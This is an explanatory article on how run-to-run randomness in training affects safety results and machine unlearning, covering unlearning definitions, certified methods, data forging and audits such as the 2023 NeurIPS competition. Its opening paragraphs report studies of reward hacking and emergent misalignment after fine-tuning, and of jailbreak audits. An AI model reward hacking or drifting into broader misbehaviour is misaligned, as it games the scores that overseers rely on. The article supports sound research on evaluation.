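Reward hacking means getting a high score on a task by exploiting flaws in how it is scored. Models that learn to do this can start to misbehave in other ways too. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tried to prevent this wider misbehaviour in a 70-billion-parameter model by first training it on documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. The documents increased misbehaviour instead. On a combined measure, four runs with the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, while five runs without them scored between 0.25 and 0.36.

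The two ranges do not overlap. Of the 126 ways to divide nine runs into groups of four and five, only the actual division gives a difference in averages this large, so the probability of this result would be 1/126, or about 0.008, if the documents had no effect. Jose and Stastny note that the error bars in their main chart treat test samples as the unit and may understate the variation between runs, so they also report the comparison run by run. However, the four runs with documents seem to have started from a single document-trained model, so they show how much the result varies when researchers repeat the last stage of training, but not when they repeat the document training.

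A method can work on average and still make some models worse. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) examined methods that train a model to give more consistent answers. The most effective one lowered the rate of reward hacking by 27.7 percentage points on average, but the standard deviation across runs was 28.6 points, and the rate rose in roughly a fifth of runs. A developer who used this method would still need to test the resulting model.

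With few seeds, even the number of vulnerable models can be unclear. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and looked for harmful behaviour on unrelated subjects. They found a statistically significant increase in two models with one seed, and in those two plus three more with the other. Harmful behaviour in those three had also increased with the first seed, though not significantly, so the runs may be more similar than they look from the counts.

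Schreiber and Goldstein propose stopping the fine-tuning early, before harmful behaviour appears. The right stopping point also varied between runs. For Qwen3-235B, the last safe checkpoint was at step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other. A developer who applied the first run's limit to the second would have stopped too late. The method may still work if the developer tests checkpoints during every run.

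#### Claims about the next version

A model retrained from scratch is another run of the recipe, even if the data and seed stay the same. Chang and colleagues suggest that such a model may need its own search for jailbreaks. Their results better support reusing an audit when the developer keeps the pre-trained model and repeats the same post-training, although the average failure rate can still shift by a few points.

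Models that had looked equally safe can also diverge after further training. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six copies of a partly pre-trained language model and continued pre-training each on a different type of text, for about 1% as long as the earlier pre-training. They then fine-tuned all six on the same instructions and safety examples. The resulting models were within about one percentage point of each other in following instructions, refusing harmful requests and general ability.

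The next stage of training was again the same for all six models and aimed to make their answers more helpful. The refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 32.2 percentage points for the model whose pre-training had ended with ordinary web text, and by 24.0 points for the one whose pre-training had ended with text about safety. These are averages over three seeds, with standard deviations below one point, so chance in the later stages is unlikely to explain the difference. An auditor who tested the two models before this stage would have had no reason to expect it.

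The order of the data mattered as well as its content. When Lu and colleagues trained two copies of a model on the same web and safety texts in opposite orders, the copy trained on the safety text last kept more of its refusals. However, models trained on safety text last also refused more harmless requests. The protection from the safety text depended on how much training had come before it. Safety text about 1% as long as the earlier pre-training prevented a loss of 9.1 points, but safety text about 0.01% as long prevented a loss of only 0.5.

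## What does "as if the data had never been used" mean when retraining is random?

Developers who remove someone's data usually aim for a model that behaves as if the data had never been used. Since retraining without the data can produce many different models, this aim can mean several things. It could require the unlearned model to resemble one particular retrained model, or it could require the unlearning procedure to produce each kind of model about as often as retraining does. Under some definitions, an honest developer can fail by bad luck, and under others, nobody can check the result from the model alone.

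### Weights, predictions and distributions

As before, A is the training procedure, D is the training data, S is the forget set and D ∖ S is the retain set. Let θᵤ be the weights of the unlearned model and θᵣ the weights of a retrained model.

The simplest definition requires the weights to be close:

‖θᵤ − θᵣ‖ ≤ τ,

where ‖…‖ is the ordinary distance between two lists of numbers and τ is a tolerance. This makes one retrained model the reference. Retrained models with different seeds can have weights that are far apart, so a genuinely retrained model could fail when an auditor compares it with another. Reordering a network's neurons also changes its weights without changing its function. A looser version of the definition accepts any weights that training on the retain set could have reached.

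Another approach is to compare predictions. Yu and colleagues define *retrain equivalence* on m test inputs x₁, …, xₘ as

d(θᵤ, θᵣ) = (1/m) Σᵢ ‖Pred(θᵤ, xᵢ) − Pred(θᵣ, xᵢ)‖² ≤ τ.

This handles reordered neurons, but the reference is still a single retrained model. Pairs of Summers and Dinneen's small image classifiers disagreed on about 10.7% of test images. If Pred is 1 for the class a model chooses and 0 for the others, each disagreement adds 2 to the sum, so d between two such models is about 0.21. A tolerance below 0.21 would reject many genuinely retrained models, and one well above it could accept a model that has forgotten nothing, especially if few of the test images come from the forget set.

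The remaining definition compares probabilities. Two random outcomes X and Y are *(ε, δ)-indistinguishable* if, for every set Q of possible outcomes,

Pr[X ∈ Q] ≤ e^ε Pr[Y ∈ Q] + δ and Pr[Y ∈ Q] ≤ e^ε Pr[X ∈ Q] + δ.

*Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) applies this with X as the unlearned model and Y as a model made from the retain set alone. The reference is now a distribution of models. Suppose that 40% of retrained models put Anna in the right age group. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, the unlearning procedure must have between a 36% and a 44% chance of producing a model that does the same. The same limits apply to every other property of the model, whether or not an auditor tests it.

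The next table shows what different values of ε allow when δ is zero. In the middle column, an observer receives either an unlearned or a retrained model, with equal probability, and has to guess which it is.

| ε | Highest possible chance of a correct guess | Highest possible frequency of a behaviour that 1% of retrained models show |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 2.7% |
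| 3 | 95.3% | 20.1% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 99.3% |

*Exact unlearning* means that the distribution is the same as for retraining, so ε and δ are both zero. Retraining from scratch achieves this, and some methods do it with less computation. A developer can go back to a checkpoint saved before any of the forget set was used and continue training without it. Another method divides the data into parts, trains a separate network on each and combines their answers, so that a deletion affects only one network. The reference for that method is retraining on divided data, which may give less accurate results than training a single network on all the data.

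*Approximate unlearning* covers methods that don't meet this standard. *Certified* methods come with a proof that ε and δ stay below stated values. *Heuristic* methods, such as further training on the retain set or training the model to do worse on the forget set, have no such proof. According to Sarmasarkar and colleagues, most certified methods work only if the loss is convex or has a unique minimum, which excludes ordinary neural networks.

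### A reference procedure of the developer's choice

Certified unlearning doesn't require the reference to be the original training recipe. Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, call U an (ε, δ)-unlearning procedure for A if there is some reference procedure R such that, for every dataset D and forget set S,

U(A(D), D, S) and R(D ∖ S) are (ε, δ)-indistinguishable.

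R can be any procedure that uses only the retain set. Setting R = A gives the stricter definition found in some earlier work, with the original recipe as the reference. Koloskova and colleagues mostly use a different reference, which retrains the model and then applies the unlearning procedure with nothing to forget:

R(D ∖ S) = U(A(D ∖ S), D ∖ S, ∅).

*A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data* (2025) prefers this kind of definition because earlier ones required the unlearning procedure to be random even when there was nothing to delete.

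Koloskova and colleagues' method shows why the choice of reference matters. It first scales the weights down if their overall length exceeds a limit C. It then continues training on the retain set, limiting the size of each correction and adding random noise at every step. The proof compares the result with a retrained model given the same treatment. After scaling, the original and retrained models are at most 2C apart, and the noise gradually hides the remaining difference. This works for any loss, because the proof does not depend on where the loss has its low points.

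The noise can also lower the unlearned model's accuracy, say by five percentage points. The guarantee still holds, because a retrained model that went through the same noisy steps would lose about as much accuracy. But an auditor who compared the unlearned model with ordinary retrained models would find a clear difference and might wrongly conclude that the certificate was false. *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (2026), which uses the same reference, notes that "certified" refers to closeness to this reference distribution and not to passing any particular audit.

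How much noise the guarantee needs depends on how the developer adds it. The simplest method adds it all at once, with a variance for each weight of

8C² ln(1.25/δ)/ε².

With C = 1, ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the standard deviation of the noise is about 9.7 for each weight, while the whole list of weights has a length of at most 1, so the model would be useless. Spreading the noise over many training steps means adding less at each step, and the training in between corrects some of the error.

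The definition does not require the model to be useful. A procedure that discards the trained model and returns random, untrained weights meets it with ε = δ = 0, since R can do the same. A certificate therefore means little without a separate measurement of accuracy.

The reference distribution can also be narrower than the full range of retrained models. Sarmasarkar and colleagues consider an observer who knows the starting weights and the data order, so they allow a different R for each combination of the two and require the guarantee to hold for every combination, not just on average. The only randomness left is what the observer cannot see, such as the added noise. This may suit a developer who has published the seed, but a model retrained with another seed could fall outside this reference distribution even though it never used the deleted data.

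Some models meet the definition without any unlearning. A training procedure has *differential privacy* if adding or removing one example hardly changes its output distribution. *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) shows that a model trained this way already counts as unlearned, with the same ε and δ. This covers the removal of one example. The guarantee weakens for larger forget sets, as Sarmasarkar and colleagues note. When δ = 0, the standard bound multiplies ε by the number of examples. An ε of 0.1 for one photograph becomes 10 for 100 photographs, which allows some behaviours to be about 22,000 times as likely as after retraining.

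### The mirror model test

*Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?* (Brimhall, Mathew and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter definition in the form of a game. An observer knows the original model, the training data, the forget set, and the training and unlearning procedures. The observer then receives either the unlearned model or a *mirror model*, trained from scratch on the retain set, and has to tell which it is. A method achieves *computational unlearning* if no observer with realistic computing power can beat random guessing by more than a negligible amount. The observer sees the model's weights in one version of the game and only its outputs in the other.

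Brimhall and colleagues tested four published methods on ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10. Their observer could distinguish all four from mirror models. One of the four is certified, but this result does not necessarily contradict its certificate, which allows a larger difference than the game does.

They also prove that a deterministic unlearning method can pass only if it produces exactly the same model as retraining. This is because the observer can run the method on the original model and check whether the result matches the model received. The result will always match an unlearned model but will almost never match a mirror model, because retraining is random.

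By the same reasoning, a developer who retrained from scratch with seed 42 would fail the mirror model test if the observer knew the seed, even though the model contains no trace of the deleted data. The observer could repeat the run and recognise the result. Under Koloskova and colleagues' definition, the same developer passes with ε = δ = 0, because R can be retraining with seed 42. The mirror model test can therefore detect which procedure a developer used as well as whether any influence of the data remains.

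Differential privacy can satisfy the mirror model test, but Brimhall and colleagues show that the model must then be no more useful than an untrained one. Removing any one example can change the model's distribution only negligibly. Removing every example in turn therefore also changes it negligibly, so a model trained on all the data has to be almost indistinguishable from a model trained on none. In practice, a developer has to accept some detectable difference and use ε and δ to state how large it may be.

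### Why matching weights prove nothing

*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, by Thudi, Jia and colleagues, shows that training on two datasets with no examples in common can produce the same stored weights. The argument relies on batch averaging. For each example in a batch, the program computes a *gradient*, a list of numbers showing how the loss would change with each weight. It then averages these gradients, and only the average affects the weights.

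Different batches can have the same average gradient. Suppose that, for one weight, the gradients of the three examples in one batch are 1, 2 and 6, and those in another batch are 2, 3 and 4. Both average 3, so both batches change the weight by the same amount. If the 6 came from Anna's photograph and the second batch doesn't include it, no one can tell from the new weight alone whether the program used her photograph.

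A real network has many weights, and the averages would have to match for all of them at once. Large batches make a close match more likely. If the gradients of individual examples have a total variance of σ², the average over b randomly chosen examples is at least r away from the overall mean with a probability of at most

σ²/(br²).

With σ² = 1 and r = 0.1, this limit is 10% for batches of 1,000 examples and 0.1% for batches of 100,000. Most large batches therefore have nearly the same average gradient. For a small classifier of handwritten digits, Thudi and colleagues found batches without a chosen example that led to almost the same weights as the original batch. With batches of 1,000, the two sets of weights were about 0.000001 apart.

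If a definition accepts all weights reachable from the retain set, the original model may already qualify, so a developer could do nothing and claim success. This is a contradiction, because the same weights would count as both trained on Anna's photograph and free of it. Thudi and colleagues therefore want developers to prove which procedure they used. This applies even to certified methods, since an auditor still needs evidence that the developer ran the certified procedure.

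### Possible is not the same as probable

Definitions based on probability avoid this contradiction. A fair die and a loaded die can both land on six, so a single six doesn't tell us which die was rolled, but the two dice have different distributions. Similarly, training may produce the same weights with or without Anna's photograph, but be much more likely to produce them in one case.

Thudi and colleagues anticipate this reply. They argue that a developer could choose batches from the retain set with whatever probabilities reproduce the original distribution. Training without the photograph would then produce the same models, with the same probabilities, as training with it.

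But the definition that Koloskova and colleagues use rules this out, because it requires the same R to work for every dataset and forget set. Suppose two companies have the same retain set, but one also trained on Anna's photographs and the other on Ben's. When asked to delete the photographs, both leave their models unchanged. R receives the same data in both cases, so it has only one output distribution, and both companies' models would have to match it. This is possible only if training with Anna's photographs and training with Ben's give nearly the same distribution of models. In that case the photographs had little influence, and leaving the models alone is reasonable. A way of choosing batches that imitates the effect of Anna's photographs would not work for Ben's.

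Thudi and colleagues are still right that nobody can verify removal by looking at one set of weights. The probabilities in the definition describe a procedure's possible outputs, and one model is not enough to determine them.

### Do exact matches occur?

A separate objection is that real batches almost never match exactly. *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023), by Baluta and colleagues, gives conditions under which no other set of examples could have produced the same training step. An auditor can check these conditions efficiently, and they held at every checkpoint in the experiments, including some that the earlier method would have counted as reproducible with other data. In a talk on the paper, Baluta presented such a test as a way to settle copyright disputes over what a company trained on.

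The two groups disagree partly because they define a match differently. Thudi and colleagues accept a small error at each step, since different hardware can round numbers differently. Baluta and colleagues require exact equality, because training can amplify a small error into a clearly different model.

Suliman, Halimi and colleagues argue in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) that an auditor can insist on zero error only with the original hardware and software. When they repeated the training steps of a small digit classifier in deterministic mode, they got no error on the same type of GPU and an error of about 0.000001 on a different type. They also measured the error from known ways of substituting data. When every example in a batch was different, this error was at least 10,000 times the largest rounding error with 32-bit or ordinary 16-bit numbers.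 With bfloat16, a less precise 16-bit format common in AI training, it was still about 100 times the largest rounding error.

Detection is harder when only one example differs, as may be the case when someone asks for one photograph to be deleted. With bfloat16 and batches of 100, the error from replacing one example was sometimes no larger than ordinary rounding error.

Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025) study how rare suitable substitutes are in *The Measure of Deception*. Under certain conditions, the volume of possible data points whose gradient is within ε of a given gradient shrinks in proportion to ε^((d − r)/2), where ε is a tolerance for error, d is the number of values in a data point, and r depends on the model. If d − r = 100 and ε = 0.01, this factor is 10⁻¹⁰⁰, so a randomly chosen example would practically never match. The result doesn't exclude a deliberately constructed match, but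 Dixit and colleagues argue that constructed data would look unusual enough for an auditor to notice.

Duplicates are an exception, because if Anna and a friend both uploaded the same photograph, the two copies have identical gradients and the friend's copy can replace hers without any error. *zkUnlearner* (2025), which proposes cryptographic proofs of unlearning, therefore checks for suspiciously similar examples as well as making the choice of batches publicly verifiable.

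None of these results makes the final weights alone sufficient evidence. The test by Baluta and colleagues applies to a training step, so an auditor needs the data and the weights from before and after that step.

### When the order of training matters

Many practical unlearning methods for language models use only the forget set, because processing the rest of the data again takes too much compute. Yu and colleagues call these methods *local* and argue that they cannot guarantee retrain equivalence for models trained in several stages.

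Their proof concerns the linear models described earlier, which train on two datasets in turn. At each stage, the weights θ minimise

‖Xθ − y‖² + μ‖θ − θ_prev‖²,

where X contains the inputs, y contains the correct answers and θ_prev is the result of the previous stage. The second term keeps the weights close to where they were, and μ sets how strongly. Because of this term, the order of the stages affects the final weights. Let Δ₀ be the difference between the weights of two models trained in opposite orders.

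Both models then unlearn the same k examples by *gradient ascent*, which changes the weights to increase the error on those examples. If X_S contains their inputs and η is the step size, the difference after t steps is

Δₜ = (I + M)ᵗ Δ₀, with M = (2η/k) X_SᵀX_S.

The correct answers cancel because both updates contain them in the same way. An earlier formula for ordinary training, I − ηH, had a minus sign, so differences shrank wherever the loss curved upward. Gradient ascent reverses the sign, so the same curvature makes differences grow.

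The theorem states that, after enough steps, the distance between the two models' predictions is at least

d ≥ (σ²‖PΔ₀‖²/4m)(1 + ρ)²ᵗ.

PΔ₀ is the part of the initial difference that affects predictions on the forget set, and the positive number ρ describes how fast this part grows. The factor σ reflects how much this part shows up in predictions on the m test inputs. Each step multiplies the difference in predictions by at least roughly 1 + ρ. The exponent is 2t rather than t because d is a squared distance.

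For example, suppose a model has one weight, w, and the loss on the forget set is (w − 1)². With a step size of 0.05, each step of gradient ascent multiplies the distance from 1 by 1.1. Two models that start at 1.2 and 1.3 are 0.1 apart. After 50 steps they are about 11.7 apart, and the squared distance between them has grown nearly 14,000-fold.

If both models were within τ of the same retrained model, the distance d between them could be at most 4τ, so if d exceeds 4τ, at least one of them has failed. However, the error in this setting has no upper limit, so gradient ascent eventually ruins both models. Developers avoid this by stopping early, and the theorem does not show that the differences between the models matter by then.

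Yu and colleagues therefore tested early unlearning in five language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on four datasets: general instructions, facts about invented authors, mathematics problems, and refusals of unsafe requests. They placed the refusals first, second, third or last, and kept the other three datasets in the same order. They then tried to remove the refusals with three local methods, using one pass through the refusal data.

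The results depended strongly on the order. With gradient ascent, the change in accuracy on mathematics problems differed between orders by up to 24 percentage points for Llama 2 13B and 28 for Qwen2.5 14B. In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method, the refusals were hardest to remove when they had come last. Some models diverged during unlearning even though their predictions had been almost identical beforehand.

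The order also affected what a model forgot. In a smaller experiment, Yu and colleagues taught a three-billion-parameter model two harmful answers and one refusal for each of 40 unsafe requests, in six orders. They then tried to remove one of the harmful answers. In the two orders where the model had learned that answer first, the other harmful answer also became less likely than the refusal. In the other four, only the targeted answer became less likely. Testing only for the targeted wording would have missed this difference.

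Random variation probably explains some of the gaps between orders. Because of the cost, Yu and colleagues repeated the main experiment with different seeds only for small models. In the results they show for Qwen2.5 1.5B with four seeds, models with the same order stayed close together for the first few unlearning steps and then spread apart. The experiments included no retrained models, so they show that the unlearned models differed from each other but not how far each was from a retrained one.

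### Does each order have its own reference?

The argument that two models cannot both succeed assumes that they share one retrained target. Whether they do depends on what the developer removes.

The assumption is reasonable in the experiments with four datasets. Removing the refusals from any of the training orders leaves instructions, then invented authors, then mathematics. All four models therefore have the same reference recipe, although this recipe can still produce different models with different seeds.

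The assumption fails if someone asks to delete a few examples from one training stage. Suppose one model was trained on hospital records and then on textbooks, and another was trained on the same data in the opposite order. A patient asks both developers to remove one record. Retraining would keep each model's order, so the retrained models would differ just as the originals did. The unlearned models should then differ too, and an unlearning method that made them identical would be wrong for at least one of them.

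A weaker version of the theorem still holds when the models have separate targets. Suppose an unlearned model passes if its predictions are within 0.1 of its target, with distance measured as the square root of d. If both models share a target, both can pass only while they are within 0.2 of each other. If their targets are 1.0 apart, both can pass only while they are between 0.8 and 1.2 apart. A difference that grows by 10% per step takes about 19 steps to go from 0.2 to 1.2. Separate targets therefore only delay the failure, because the targets stay fixed while gradient ascent keeps driving the models apart.

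The stronger claim, that local methods also fail after a few steps, does not follow when the targets are separate. A method might bring each model close to its own target if it stopped at the right time. The developer would need a way to tell when to stop, and the forget set alone may not provide one.

The result does not cover methods that use the retain set, methods that prepare for deletion during training, or certified methods that require stronger assumptions or greater access. For example, Koloskova and colleagues propose noisy training that uses the retain set and hides differences between starting points, whereas gradient ascent increases them. Their method requires more computation and may reduce accuracy.

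### What one delivered model can show

A distributional definition describes how often a procedure produces each kind of model, so a single delivered model has no ε of its own. Estimating ε requires many models from the same procedure, but one model can still provide evidence against a developer's claim.

Suppose a training document contained a random 20-digit number that appeared nowhere else. A retrained model would have about a 10⁻²⁰ chance of producing the number in one attempt. If the developer claims ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, and the claim is true, an unlearned model has at most about a 0.00001 chance of producing it. An auditor who asks for the number once and gets it has strong evidence that the claim is false or that the developer did not follow the procedure.

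Most evidence is weaker. If 1% of retrained models classify Anna's photograph correctly, a procedure with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0 may produce such a model up to 1.1% of the time. Anna might reasonably be suspicious if the delivered model classifies her photograph correctly, but if 1,000 people in her position checked their own photographs, about 11 could get the same result from a procedure that met its guarantee.

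An auditor learns even less from a model that passes every test. The deleted data may affect the model only on inputs the auditor did not try, and the original model might have passed the same tests.

A valid proof about the procedure does not guarantee that the data's influence was removed in every individual case. For example, a procedure could retrain from scratch for most requests but return the original model unchanged for one in every 100,000, on average. It would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.00001. A person whose request was among the exceptions would still have a valid certificate, even though the model had been trained on their data.

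## How can an audit compare a model with many retrained models?

An auditor who can rerun both training and unlearning can produce many unlearned models and many retrained ones, then look for a test that distinguishes the two groups. If a test does this well, the unlearning procedure does not replicate retraining, and the test's error rates give a lower bound on ε. This can take hundreds or thousands of training runs.

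### Estimating ε from a test's mistakes

Suppose a test labels each model either "unlearned" or "retrained". The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of unlearned models that it labels "retrained", and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of retrained models that it labels "unlearned".

If unlearning is (ε, δ)-indistinguishable from retraining, both kinds of model must receive each label about equally often. The test labels a share 1 − FNR of the retrained models "retrained", and a share FPR of the unlearned ones, so the definition requires

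1 − FNR ≤ e^ε FPR + δ.

The label "unlearned" gives a second condition, 1 − FPR ≤ e^ε FNR + δ. Solving both for ε gives the estimate

ε̂ = max{ln((1 − δ − FPR)/FNR), ln((1 − δ − FNR)/FPR)}.

With a false positive rate of 0.10, a false negative rate of 0.30 and δ = 0, the two values are ln(0.9/0.3) = 1.10 and ln(0.7/0.1) = 1.95, so the estimate is 1.95. If these error rates were exact, a developer's claim of ε = 1 and δ = 0 would be false. The true ε could be higher than 1.95, because a better test might make fewer mistakes.

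An auditor can only estimate the error rates from a limited number of models. If a test sorts 512 unlearned and 512 retrained models without a mistake, the formula gives an infinite ε. But the 95% confidence interval for each error rate extends to about 0.7%, and with both error rates that high, the formula gives an ε of only 4.9. A cautious auditor therefore uses the upper ends of the intervals to calculate ε.

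### The scoring system of the NeurIPS competition

In 2023, the organisers of the first unlearning competition at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, built a scoring system on this formula. The 1,121 teams worked on the age classifier described earlier. The forget set was about 2% of the training data, and no person had photographs in both the forget set and the retain set. Triantafillou and colleagues describe the evaluation, which works as follows:

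1. Train N original models on all the data and N retrained models on the retain set, with different seeds. Apply the unlearning method to each original model to get N unlearned models.
2. Show one photograph from the forget set to every unlearned and retrained model. Record the probability p that each model gives to the correct age group, and convert it to ln(p/(1 − p)), which makes the distribution of scores closer to a bell curve.
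3. Try many simple tests on these 2N scores. Some use one threshold and label every model above it the same way. Others use two thresholds and label the models between them.
4. Calculate ε̂ for each test and keep the largest value.
5. Repeat this for every photograph in the forget set, convert each ε̂ to points, and average the points.

An audit needs tests with two thresholds because some unlearning methods produce scores with the right average but too little spread. Suppose 90% of unlearned models and 30% of retrained models score between two values, and both groups have the same median. A single threshold at the median would separate the groups no better than guessing. Labelling a model "unlearned" whenever it scores between the two values gives the error rates of 0.10 and 0.30 from the example above.

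A photograph earns 1 point if ε̂ is below 0.5, half a point if it is between 0.5 and 1, a quarter of a point between 1 and 1.5, and so on:

points = 2/2ⁿ, with n = ⌊ε̂/0.5⌋ + 1,

where ⌊…⌋ means rounding down. An estimate of 1.95 falls into the fourth bin and earns 0.125 points. The formula that Triantafillou and colleagues print lacks the "+ 1", which would double every score. Their text numbers the bins from 1, however, and the organisers' earlier *Evaluation for the NeurIPS Machine Unlearning Competition* (2023) confirms that the first bin earns 1 point. It has 13 bins, ending at 6.5, because N was 512 in the contest. The smallest error rate above zero is then 1/512, so the largest finite estimate is ln 511, or about 6.2.

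The final score multiplies the average number of points by two ratios, which compare the unlearned models' accuracy on the retain set and on test data with that of the retrained models. This penalises methods that damage the model. Sebastian, the entry with the best forgetting score, lost the most at this step because it prunes 99% of the weights before fine-tuning.

An average can hide poor results for individual people. A method scores about 0.5 if it earns full points on half the photographs and almost none on the rest, or if its ε̂ is between 0.5 and 1 on every photograph. The organisers considered using the worst photograph's ε̂ instead, but expected this to be too pessimistic and to make most methods look alike. Triantafillou and colleagues later found that some photographs had an ε̂ close to the maximum under all twelve methods they examined.

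Choosing the strongest of many tests also exaggerates ε. Three unlearned models and only one retrained model can easily land above a very high threshold by chance. The formula then gives ln 3, or 1.10, even if the two distributions are identical, so exact retraining could lose points too. To measure this effect, Triantafillou and colleagues chose the thresholds with one set of models and calculated the error rates with another. The methods' scores rose somewhat, but their ranking stayed the same.

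### Saving on training runs

For their later analysis, Triantafillou and colleagues raised N to 1,024 and usually repeated the whole evaluation 20 times to get confidence intervals. They compared several ways of reusing models across repetitions.

| Setup | Original models to train | Retrained models to train |
|---|---|---|
| "Full": new models for every repetition | 20,480 | 20,480 |
| Bootstrapping: each repetition draws from a shared pool | 8,192 | 8,192 |
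| "Reuse-N-N": the same models in every repetition | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| "Reuse-N-1": a single original model | 1 | 1,024 |

The contest used "Reuse-N-1" with N = 512 and no repetitions, which required 513 training runs. The organisers ran each team's method 512 times on the same original model and allowed eight hours in total, or just under a minute per run.

The cheaper setups gave similar scores to "Full" and the same ranking, except for "Reuse-N-1", which underestimated an entry called Fanchuan. Triantafillou and colleagues suggest that Fanchuan, which adds no random noise of its own, could not produce the whole range of retrained models from one original model, especially if that original was unusual. "Reuse-N-1" compares the descendants of one training run with retrained models from 512 or more runs, so a method can score worse for a lack of variety that the auditor caused. Lanyon and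 colleagues found that unlearned models' scores often vary more than retrained models' scores, which is another reason to start from several originals.

Even "Reuse-N-N" takes far more compute than the single retraining run that unlearning is meant to avoid. Triantafillou and colleagues point out that using that much compute makes sense only if the result also holds for later deletion requests. They tested how well the methods transferred to a second task, recognising handwritten characters. Some contest entries still beat older methods after light adjustment, but a small search found no good settings for Fanchuan.

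### What simpler comparisons miss

The most common measure in research on unlearning is the *accuracy gap*, the difference between the unlearned and retrained models' average accuracy on the forget set. It needs few models and is easy to explain. Triantafillou and colleagues found it a poor substitute for their score, because several methods with similar gaps had very different forgetting scores. The gap was enough to identify the worst method, which only continued training on the retain set. That method left accuracy on the forget set at 93.6%, compared with 85.6% for retrained models.

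The choice of forget set matters as much as the measure. *Rethinking Evaluation Methods for Machine Unlearning* (Wichert and Sikdar, 2024) reports that randomly chosen forget sets usually produce unlearned models very similar to the original. A method that does almost nothing could then appear successful, because retraining without a few typical examples would hardly change the model either. With larger forget sets, or examples chosen for their strong influence on the model, the unlearned models differed clearly from retrained ones.

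Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, also target vulnerable examples, and they separate two questions that audits often combine. The first is whether an output on an example comes from an unlearned or a retrained model, which concerns how closely a method imitates retraining. The second is whether the example was unlearned or was never in the training data, which matters to someone who wants to hide that a company ever had their data. For a method based on gradient ascent, the paper's tests identified at least 20% of the targeted images at a false positive rate of 1%. For short word sequences in a language model, the figure reached 54%. Average-case tests had substantially underestimated the leakage.

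### Comparing forgotten examples with unseen ones

In *Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation*, Tu, Hu and Ma (2024) turn the second question into a game. They divide a dataset into a retain set, a forget set and an equally large unused set. A model trains on the retain and forget sets, then unlearns the forget set. An attacker receives the unlearned model and an example, and must guess whether the example comes from the forget set or the unused set.

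The attacker's advantage is the difference between the share of forgotten examples and the share of unused examples that it labels "forgotten". A perfect unlearning method should reduce this to zero, but an accidental difference between the two sets can prevent that. Suppose a useless attack labels all cats, and nothing else, "forgotten". If 70% of the forget set and 40% of the unused set are cats, its advantage is 0.3, even against a retrained model that was trained on neither set.

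Tu and colleagues remove this bias by swapping the forget set and the unused set and running the experiment again. If a₁ and a₂ are the differences before and after the swap, the advantage becomes

|a₁ + a₂|/2.

In the cat example, a₁ is 0.3 and a₂ is −0.3, so the advantage is zero. Any attack on retrained models also has zero advantage once the results are averaged over seeds. Tu and colleagues prove that if the audit used two overlapping random splits instead, some attack could get an advantage of 1 even against retraining.

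They define a method's *unlearning quality* as 1 minus the highest advantage that any attack achieves. If the method is (ε, δ)-indistinguishable from retraining, the advantage can be at most

2(1 − (2 − 2δ)/(e^ε + 1)).

For δ = 0 and ε = 0.1, this limit is about 0.10. It reaches 1 at ε = 1.1, so it gives no information about methods with a larger ε. Tu and colleagues checked the connection on models trained with differential privacy at ε = 50, 150 and 600. Quality fell as ε rose, as they expected, but these values are too large to test the limit.

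For ordinary image classifiers, retraining had an unlearning quality of 0.993, and the best approximate method had 0.888. Leaving the model unchanged still scored 0.587, slightly more than two methods that changed only the last layer (0.574 and 0.576). Tu and colleagues attribute the unchanged model's high score partly to the weakness of current attacks. The measure may rank methods well, but a quality of 0.6 does not mean that a method removed 60% of the data's influence.

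### Guessing what the model forgot

Sarmasarkar and colleagues published an auditor in July 2026 that estimates ε without training any retrained models. It works in four steps:

1. Set aside m groups of examples as candidates for forgetting. A group can be as small as one photograph.
2. In each run, choose half the groups at random, train on them together with the retain set, and then unlearn them. The model never sees the other groups.
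3. From the unlearned model alone, guess which groups it trained on and forgot. The auditor may skip uncertain groups, but must name equal numbers of forgotten and unseen ones.
4. Count the correct guesses, average the count over many runs, and convert it to a lower bound on ε.

To guess well, the auditor first carries out separate calibration runs. These measure unlearned models' typical confidence on each example, both when the example has been unlearned and when it was never in the training data.

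The retain set is the same in every run, so one reference distribution serves for all of them. If the method meets its guarantee with δ = 0, every unlearned model's distribution is within ε of this reference, and any two are within 2ε of each other. With two groups, one of them forgotten, the chance of guessing correctly is therefore at most e^(2ε)/(e^(2ε) + 1). An auditor who is right 90% of the time can conclude that e^(2ε) is at least 9, which makes ε at least 1.10, ignoring sampling error. If there are M equally likely ways to choose the forgotten groups, the chance of naming all of them correctly is at most

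e^(2ε)/(e^(2ε) + M − 1).

Using more groups allows a higher bound, but the groups are then smaller and leave fainter traces. For uncertified methods, Sarmasarkar and colleagues treated each of 4,500 photographs as its own group and made 3,000 guesses per run. Certified methods left traces too faint for this, so the team used six groups of 750 photographs.

They tested small image classifiers on CIFAR-100, a collection of images in 100 classes, and a network that predicts the next character in Shakespeare's plays. On CIFAR-100, they either chose the forget set at random or took it from mostly different classes than the retain set. Each number below is a lower bound on ε at 95% confidence.

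| Unlearning method | CIFAR-100, random forget set | CIFAR-100, different classes | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping with noise (certified) | about 0 | about 0 | not tested |
| Correction based on the loss curvature | 142.5 | 10 | 4.18 |
| Further training on the retain set | 81.5 | 84 | 16.06 |
| Gradient ascent on the forget set, then further training | 79.5 | 86 | 0.17 |
| Alternating ascent and ordinary training | 96–101 | 0–66 | 0.17–14.42 |

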